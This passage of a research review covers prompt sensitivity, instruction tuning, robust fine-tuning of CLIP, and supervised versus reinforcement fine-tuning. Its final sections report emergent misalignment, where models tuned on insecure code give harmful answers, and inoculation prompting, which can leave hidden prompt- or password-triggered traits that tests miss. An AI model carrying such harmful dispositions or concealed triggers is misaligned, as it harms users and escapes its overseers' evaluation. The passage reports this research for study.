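Much of the benefit of instruction tuning in these experiments came from learning the answer format. Before training, the T5 model gave a permitted label 27% of the time on new classification tasks, and 12.8% of its answers were correct. Training on a single item per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, which made the model about as accurate as picking a permitted label at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model also learned something beyond the format.

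These results seem to conflict with FLAN's, where training without instructions lowered performance on new tasks. The design of the experiments may explain part of the difference. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, the prompts still contained two worked examples, and when they falsified the examples, the definitions were still there, so either could make up for the loss of the other.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, tested T5 models trained on the same collection with and without worked examples. In one test, they replaced each task's definition with the definition of a randomly chosen task. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

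| Kind of task | Correct definition, no examples | Wrong definition, no examples | Correct definition, two examples | Wrong definition, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a question is answerable | 49.8 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 3.0 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Type of remark in a dialogue | 43.2 | 2.7 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| Word analogies | 19.7 | 1.8 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Inference | 40.1 | 1.2 | 46.6 | 28.3 |

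Without examples, the wrong definition sharply reduced accuracy, so the models were clearly using the definition. With two examples, they recovered most of the lost accuracy on most of these tasks. But the scores of 1% to 3% are far below what guessing among the permitted labels would give, which suggests that the models were giving the wrong kind of answer. They may have used the definition mainly to learn what form the answer should take, as Kung and Peng would predict.

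Smaller edits give some evidence that the models used more than isolated keywords. In prompts without examples, shuffling the sentences of a definition left accuracy on inference at 40.0%, while shuffling its words cut it to 8.6%. Deleting only common words such as "the" and "of" cut accuracy to 31.6%.

### Larger and later models

One objection to these experiments is that the models were too small or had too little instruction tuning. Results for T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on more datasets, support this. When the models were given no labelled examples, T0++ was the only one for which Webson and Pavlick found significant differences between all their categories of template. But it still did suspiciously well with some absurd templates.

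Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, also made more use of definitions. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions at test time, its score on tasks that require a written answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even though the prompt still contained a worked example. Its classification score fell only from 45.1 to 41.7, perhaps because the list of labels remained.

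The strongest evidence for the reply comes from Si and colleagues' questions about social groups. A written instruction to code-davinci-002 overrode eight biased examples in the prompt. Because the examples encouraged the opposite behavior, the model must have used the instruction.

The original GPT-3 learned from irrelevant templates as well as much smaller models did, so size alone was not enough. An earlier study cited in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) found that larger models did worse when the prompt negated the request. The improvement in T0++ and Alpaca therefore probably came more from instruction tuning than from size. Neither model provides strong evidence about the much more capable assistants of 2026.

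### Biases that the prompt introduces

A model can use the meaning of an instruction and still react to features that have no bearing on it. Zhao and colleagues (2021) identified three biases of this kind in GPT-3, which Sadrieh (2026) summarises in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis on training models to be less sensitive to prompts:

- majority-label bias, a preference for the answer that is most frequent among the examples in the prompt
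- recency bias, a preference for answers that appear near the end of the prompt
- common-token bias, a preference for words that are frequent in the training text

Suppose a prompt contains three positive film reviews and then one negative one. Majority-label bias makes the model more likely to label the next review "positive", while recency bias pushes it towards "negative", so reordering the same four examples can change the answer. Common-token bias does not depend on examples in the prompt. If the possible answers are "book" and "artist", the model may be more likely to answer with whichever word occurs more often on the web.

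Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the preference and removes it. The user replaces the real input with one that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the model's probability for each answer. An unbiased model should give each answer the same probability, so the user rescales the probabilities to make them equal for "N/A".

In an invented case, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the review is "N/A". For a real review, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives

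0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "negative".

These are about 0.39 and 0.61 when rescaled to add up to 1, so the answer changes to "negative". The review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review. Makino and colleagues' correction for hats and scarves uses the same idea, but divides by label frequencies in the training data.

Calibration takes little compute, but it needs a known list of answers and has to be repeated for each new prompt. It also leaves the model unchanged. It assumes that the model's output for "N/A" reflects the same bias that affects real inputs, which may not hold for every task.

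Formatting also affects accuracy. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. One prompt might introduce the text with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE" followed by a dash. According to Sadrieh, they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Typical gaps were smaller, but no reader would find the question harder in one format than in another. Adding a full stop similarly changed CLIP's search rankings.

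### Familiar and unfamiliar phrasings

Instruction tuning could reduce this sensitivity by exposing a model to many phrasings. Sun and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to phrasings absent from the training data. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 new instructions for more than 80 tasks, then compared these with instructions for the same type of task from each model's training collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four groups of tasks.

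| Model | Familiar phrasings | New phrasings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The paper's text reports an average loss of more than five points, but these figures average 3.8. The losses also varied by task. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, T0++ did no worse with new phrasings, but on yes-or-no tasks from another benchmark it lost 11.4 points. The smaller Alpaca model's accuracy on tasks with several classes fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Tests of Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters showed no sign that the gap closes with size.

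Familiar wording could even matter more than correct wording. On seven datasets, the larger Flan-T5 model did better on average with an instruction seen in training but written for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right task. The wrong instruction required the same form of answer, so the model could still produce a valid label. In this experiment, a phrase from training worked much like a shortcut, indicating how to answer whether or not it described the task.

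To repair this, Sun and colleagues trained a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed before the input, and left the rest of the model unchanged. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of existing instructions. Training then rewarded correct answers and penalised differences between the model's output probabilities for a paraphrase and for the original instruction. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

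KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is zero when the distributions match. If the original instruction gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the paraphrase gives it 50%, the penalty is about 0.19.

On the benchmark with more varied tasks, accuracy with new phrasings rose from 42.9% to 46.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and from 51.9% to 53.7% for the smaller Flan-T5. Accuracy with familiar phrasings hardly changed. Training all of Flan-T5's parameters on the same paraphrases lowered its accuracy with new phrasings to about 42%, so training only the small soft prompt was important to the improvement.

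### Why prompts with the same meaning diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside models with up to 4 billion parameters. If h₀ and h₁ are a model's internal vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in the log probability of the next token is, to a first approximation, at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

where g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to changes in h₀. A model could keep this bound low by giving equivalent prompts similar vectors, as an image classifier draws together pictures of the same class. Instead, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the vectors grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the bound grew with it.

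The difference in output can be small even when its upper bound is high, and the approximation is reliable only when the two vectors are close. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the vectors to match at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the difference in output. This supports their explanation, but the result is not very surprising because the later layers then received more similar vectors.

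They also found that the template usually affected the model's raw output scores more than the question did. If a model represents each phrasing separately, training on one phrasing may help little with another. The elimination argument has the same problem if a large model learns a separate rule for each task.

### Commercial models on Brittlebench

A common hope is that larger models will outgrow these problems. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this with four kinds of change to benchmark questions:

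- word-level changes, such as typos, deleted common words, extra spaces, and split or merged words
- padding, which adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt
- augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table shows the loss, in percentage points, from the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

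| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models remain about as sensitive as open ones. The word-level results fit that conclusion, but the padding results do not. Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the smallest Llama model's by more than 20. These losses are from the worst change, so a typical change lowers scores less. Stronger models have since succeeded both commercial ones. More reasoning might have helped GPT-5, though reasoning step by step only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three word-level changes, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

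Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Brittlebench therefore splits the variance in a model's correctness into two parts,

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question,

where the variance within a question comes from its different wordings. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four wordings and another under only two of the four. The variance is 0.0625 between the questions and 0.125 within them on average, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total.

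Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in results for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are shares of the total variance, so a very accurate model can have a high share even if few of its answers change. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so random variation between runs may also inflate the share. Still, a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, which matters to anyone choosing a model from a benchmark table.

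### Training methods compared

Two 2026 studies compared ways of training models to depend less on wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and templates. Sadrieh's thesis uses nearly the same setup, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

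The simplest method, training on several templates per dataset, usually worked. When each batch contained only one template, the smaller Llama model's score with its worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This method takes more computation because the model trains on each example once per template, but extra training on a single template did not produce the same benefit.

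Simple training on several templates usually matched or beat two more elaborate methods, PPCL and CoIN, although each of these did best on one of the larger models by some measures. PPCL penalises differences between a model's output distributions for equivalent prompts, much as the soft-prompt repair does. It made outputs more consistent on the Llama models' training tasks, but this advantage did not carry over to new tasks. CoIN brings the internal vectors for equivalent prompts closer together and pushes those for different examples apart. It separated examples well when the vectors included the correct answer, which a model does not have when someone uses it.

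Sadrieh also proposed changing how training combines the updates from different phrasings. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions. Such updates can partly cancel when averaged. For example, if three phrasings produce updates of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6 to one parameter, the average is only +0.1. The proposed method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest updates, finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the updates in that direction, which gives +0.45 in this example.

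On the two smaller models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved how much the score on a single example varied between templates. It also lowered the Llama model's average accuracy and used more memory, because training had to keep a separate gradient for each template. The benefit disappeared on the two larger models, whose training updated only a small set of added parameters. The method was also not the best at improving results on the worst template. A model can also become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time, as a model trained with Prompt-TIES did on one of six difficult examples that Sadrieh inspected.

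The two studies differ on the best simple schedule. Sadrieh and Štefánik found the most reliable gains for the worst template when each batch contained a single template. In the thesis, shuffling all templates together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. The choice of schedule seems less important than using several templates at all. No method came close to solving the problem. Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remained as large as 40–57% of average performance.

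### Scoring rules and harder paraphrases

Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. The main measure in both training studies was Rouge-L, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes it does", the answer is correct but gets half the points. A prompt that encourages full sentences can therefore look worse than one that produces single words.

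When Sadrieh instead compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, the gaps between the best and worst templates were smaller on all four models, and most training methods looked equally good on the larger Qwen model. Kung and Peng found a similar effect on T0, whose classification accuracy rose from 34% to 51% when they restricted its output to permitted labels.

The objection explains only part of the sensitivity. Sun and colleagues chose among permitted answers in this way and still found that performance fell with new phrasings. The format of an answer also matters in practice, because a program that requires "yes" or "no" may fail when the model writes a sentence.

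A paraphrase can also make a question harder or easier. Sadrieh removed templates that no one could answer without extra information, such as one that asked what a question about the Eiffel Tower was "asking for" and expected the answer "other location". In Brittlebench, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default, which would slow down a human reader too. An AI judge found that only five of 2,400 questions with word-level changes had lost information needed for the answer, but a question can become harder while remaining answerable. Paraphrases by GPT-4o might make questions easier, because they may use more standard language. The strongest evidence of sensitivity to wording therefore comes from changes in spacing, capital letters and separators, which hardly affect how difficult a question is for a person.

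### Whether wording replaces the old biases

A language interface can add a bias towards familiar wording in instructions, but it does not necessarily remove task-specific bias. Code-davinci-002, for example, still used two of the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

Adding more tasks is unlikely to remove the new bias tied to wording if each task has only one phrasing, because the model can learn the phrasing along with the task. Training on several phrasings of each task addresses the problem more directly, but has only partly succeeded so far. This bias is easier to check for than many older shortcuts because users don't need labelled data. They can ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. Finding out that CLIP relies on snow to recognise polar bears, by contrast, took a collection of photographs of bears on grass.

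## Fine-tuning a general model on one task

Most of the experiments so far added something to a model's training, such as more tasks, more kinds of image or more phrasings. Fine-tuning a general model on one dataset usually narrows the tasks, the data and the use of language all at once. If broad training makes a model robust, narrow training afterwards should bring back some of the old shortcuts. Because all three usually change together, this test cannot separate the possible causes of robustness. But it does show how well the robustness lasts, which matters to anyone who adapts a general model to a particular job.

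### CLIP after training on ImageNet

Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on the two video sets. It clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

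The image encoder stayed the same, so CLIP kept all its features. The new output layer reweighted them in a way that suited ImageNet's photographs better than drawings or oddly placed objects. Radford and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently say whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations.

Effective robustness can disappear even where accuracy improves. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) give the line that links ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy in ordinary classifiers:

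logit(predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, from which the line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2. It scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.9 points. The version fitted to ImageNet scored 75.9% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 75.8%. Fitting the model to ImageNet therefore raised its ImageNetV2 accuracy by 5.8 points but reduced its effective robustness to about zero.

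Shi and colleagues' objection applies here too. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet makes the reference test more familiar to the model, so the line predicts higher accuracy on the other tests. The losses in accuracy on drawings and household objects do not depend on a reference test, but they are much smaller than the change in effective robustness suggests.

Radford and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples per class, from one to 128. CLIP's robustness advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank gradually as the number rose, and was mostly gone when they used the whole training set. Zero-shot CLIP was also more robust than a version with the same ImageNet accuracy that had been fitted to a few examples. The robustness advantage of question-answering models faded in much the same way as they were fine-tuned on more SQuAD examples.

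### The rise and fall of robustness during training

Researchers usually test a model after fine-tuning has finished, but Andreassen and colleagues tested image classifiers after every pass through the data. In models pre-trained on another dataset, effective robustness rose to a peak and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data rose throughout the decline. Models that started from random parameters had no such peak in effective robustness.

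The peak was higher in larger models and after pre-training on larger and more varied data. Adding a stage of training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes between the broader pre-training and the final task lowered the peak by about one point.

These classifiers learned from class labels, without captions or a text encoder. The team also tested one that had trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand so that they could test it on ImageNet without fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same. This is strong evidence that CLIP's robustness in zero-shot use does not require a language interface. The result also fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the training data matter most.

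A network that learns a new task often loses an old one, but limiting this loss was not enough to preserve effective robustness. A ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness. Keeping the original class names and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

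### Averaging two sets of weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a repair that keeps both models. The first step is to fine-tune CLIP as usual. The second is to average each parameter of the fine-tuned model with the same parameter of the original:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned.

Setting α = 0 gives the original CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about future data. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model.

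| Test set | Zero-shot | New output layer only | All parameters fine-tuned | Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
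| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning every parameter did far more damage than replacing the output layer, lowering the score on ImageNet-A by 12.3 points. The averaged model outperformed both of the models it combined on all six test sets. The narrow training also helped it, since its average score on shifted data was 3.5 points higher than the original CLIP's.

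When the original and fine-tuned models differ only in their output layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on most shifted data, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the original gives "lemon" a score of 6 and "orange" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model correctly answers "lemon", as the more confident original did.

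This explanation does not cover averaging every layer. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the original model and seems to stay in a region where all the weights between the original and fine-tuned ones also work well. Wortsman and colleagues report this as an observation and do not explain why it happens.

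The method also helped on six other distribution shifts, by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by at most 0.3 points. It also worked on a classifier trained on JFT without captions. All the experiments were in image classification.

A developer who chooses a learning rate by ordinary test accuracy can miss the loss of accuracy on shifted data that averaging repairs. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by up to 8 points.

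### Fitting the output layer first

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why fine-tuning every parameter does more harm. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random output layer on top of good features. Until the output layer improves, its errors also change the features, but mainly for inputs like the training data. Features for other inputs barely change, so the final output layer, which was fitted to the changed features, works poorly on them.

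An invented example shows how this happens. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has already produced a feature equal to this sum. The model multiplies the feature by an output weight v, which starts at zero. In all the training examples x₂ = 0, so training can change the feature's response to x₁ but not to x₂. If gradient descent with very small steps adjusts both the feature and v, the response to x₁ grows from 1 to about 1.27 and v settles at about 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model is right on all the training data. But its answer is x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Training v alone would have given v = 1 and the right answer everywhere.

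Kumar and colleagues' remedy is therefore to freeze the features and fit the output layer, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the second step changes nothing because no error is left to correct. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with CLIP or other pre-trained networks as the starting point.

| Method | Ordinary test data (6 datasets) | Shifted data (10 datasets) |
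|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all parameters | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Fit the output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fit the output layer, then fine-tune all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, closely resemble the training data. In one of the larger shifts, networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5%, while training only the output layer scored 79.7%.

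Measurements of the features modestly support the theory. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal about 13% further than those of unfamiliar kinds. When the output layer was fitted first, both sets of features moved less than a tenth as far.

A random output layer cannot be the whole explanation. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, which was already right 77% of the time, and average accuracy on shifted data still fell by 4.8 points. Perhaps the classifier's remaining errors were enough to distort the features.

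Fitting the output layer first also seems to prevent losses more than it produces gains. A table in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) compares Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet result with the scores of zero-shot CLIP. On the four shifted sets with figures for both, their method averages 60.5%, one point more than the zero-shot model. It gains 9.7 points on ImageNetV2 but loses 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

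Freezing the pre-trained features works well only if those features are good. With a weaker pre-trained network, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal photographs, while training only the output layer scored 66%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods over six training domains and also found that training only the output layer gave the lowest accuracy on shifted data, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. So narrow training does not always reduce robustness, and a developer has to test the particular model and shift.

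### Altered rules and altered images

The same question arises when developers fine-tune a language model to reason or act. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, and reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that accepts text and images.

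One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gave the new values. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. To test the model on altered images, the team changed the cards from black suits to red and moved the routes from New York to other cities.

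Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, except that the two rows for new direction words give the share of correct steps.

| Change in the test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
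| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, scenes as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, scenes as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in all six tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is especially strong evidence against the idea that a language interface protects against narrow training, because the prompt stated the new rule in plain words and the fine-tuned model did not follow it.

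The title overstates the card game results, since 15% is still a poor score after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier supervised stage. Without that stage, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also could not fix a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

### Why the model ignored the new rule

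Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected the cause was the prompt, which stated the same rule in every training example. Because the rule never changed, the model could stop using that part of the prompt and still fit the training examples.

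To check this, they gave the model new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones. For example, the prompt might tell it to answer with the numbers 1 to 4, while the scoring program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". On Sokoban, success under this scoring closely tracked success on the original task. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the words it had trained on.

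The remedy was to vary the rule, because more examples with the same rule would have left the shortcut in place. In each Sokoban example, four random words stood for the four directions, and the prompt explained which was which. In the card game, the values of the face cards changed between examples. Models fine-tuned this way did much better with unfamiliar instructions, and their accuracy on the original task changed little. Their success in the false test collapsed, as it should if they were now following the prompt.

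Harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards, also required training on worked reasoning. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. But the worked reasoning consisted of correct solutions from another model, which Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Their result shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning found, but it is weaker evidence that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

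The dispute has continued in 2026. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons used quite different conditions, and that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the amounts of data comparable by giving both methods the same total budget of attempted solutions. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen models then generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and better with a careful mixture of sources.

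*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists results on both sides, including a study that traced some published advantages over the usual two-stage training to software bugs. The safest reading is that the failures Chu and colleagues found are real but come largely from unvaried training data. Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage when the data are narrow, as they often are in practice.

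### Faults that spread beyond the task

In all these cases, the damage appeared on a version of the task that the model had been fine-tuned to do. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can also cause damage far outside that task. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect, now called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

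Two controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code in general does not explain it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either when the examples presented the code as educational. Vulnerabilities in the answers were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the surrounding text implied about why someone would write such code also mattered.

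A likely explanation is that the model uses the same internal features for many tasks. Suppose one feature represents an intention to harm the user, and the model's answers depend on it with a weight of 0.8 in programming, 0.5 in medical advice and 0 in arithmetic. Training on insecure code can strengthen this feature because doing so reduces the training error. If the feature rises by one unit, medical advice changes by 0.5 units, even though the training data contained no medicine, and arithmetic does not change. Strengthening a good feature can also affect many tasks, which is how instruction tuning can improve tasks that the model never trained on. The multitask argument relies on these shared features, but they can spread faults between tasks as well as skills.

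The data also don't determine which rule the model should learn, because "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user" both fit every example. The second rule is much broader, but it may be easier to learn if the model already has a feature for it. Presenting the code as educational removes the ambiguity, because writing insecure code for a lesson doesn't harm anyone.

### Describing the fault in the training prompt

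Developers can use the same effect on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, a developer might want a model to learn the content of a set of answers that all happen to be in Spanish, but not to learn to answer in Spanish. If the training prompts include "You always answer in Spanish", the model can produce the Spanish by following that instruction, so training is less likely to change its general behaviour.

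Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. The first, subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", reports that only instructions with an appropriate meaning work. The training answers are the same whichever instruction comes before them, so any difference in later behaviour must come from the instruction's wording. This is direct evidence that wording affects what a model generalises. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, by contrast, models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper instructions. Those experiments measured how fast a model learned one task, whereas inoculation concerns how far a habit spreads afterwards.

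The second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", sketches a mathematical account in which training changes a model only as far as its behaviour differs from the examples. In an invented case, 90% of the training answers show an unwanted trait, which the original model shows 5% of the time without an instruction and 80% with one. Training therefore has to raise the rate by 85 points without the instruction, but by only 10 with it. The best instruction brings out the unwanted trait in the original model as much as possible and the wanted trait as little as possible, or training will suppress the wanted trait too.

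This account also implies that the method should work poorly when an instruction cannot bring out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts it used against emergent misalignment often failed to bring out that trait, perhaps because the original models refuse harmful requests. It tested ten rewordings and got the strongest response by asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Instructions had little effect on some other traits. The method also cannot address shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because a developer has to know about a fault in the data to describe it.

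Even a good instruction does not remove the trait completely. The first of the 2025 papers found that models inoculated against emergent misalignment still gave harmful answers, though very rarely, and that these answers may be more common in some contexts. Inoculation also had unexplained side effects. For example, inoculating a model against Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters.

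More seriously, the trait can become tied to the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that fixed training prompts can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. A model might then behave well in most conversations but badly when a user's wording resembles the training instruction, much like a model with a deliberately planted trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes using the instruction on only part of the training data, to make the trigger narrower and protect the wanted traits. In one extension, the unwanted behaviour depends on a password, and the training data include clean examples with wrong passwords. However, the model still has the trait, and tests that don't include the triggering words will not reveal it.
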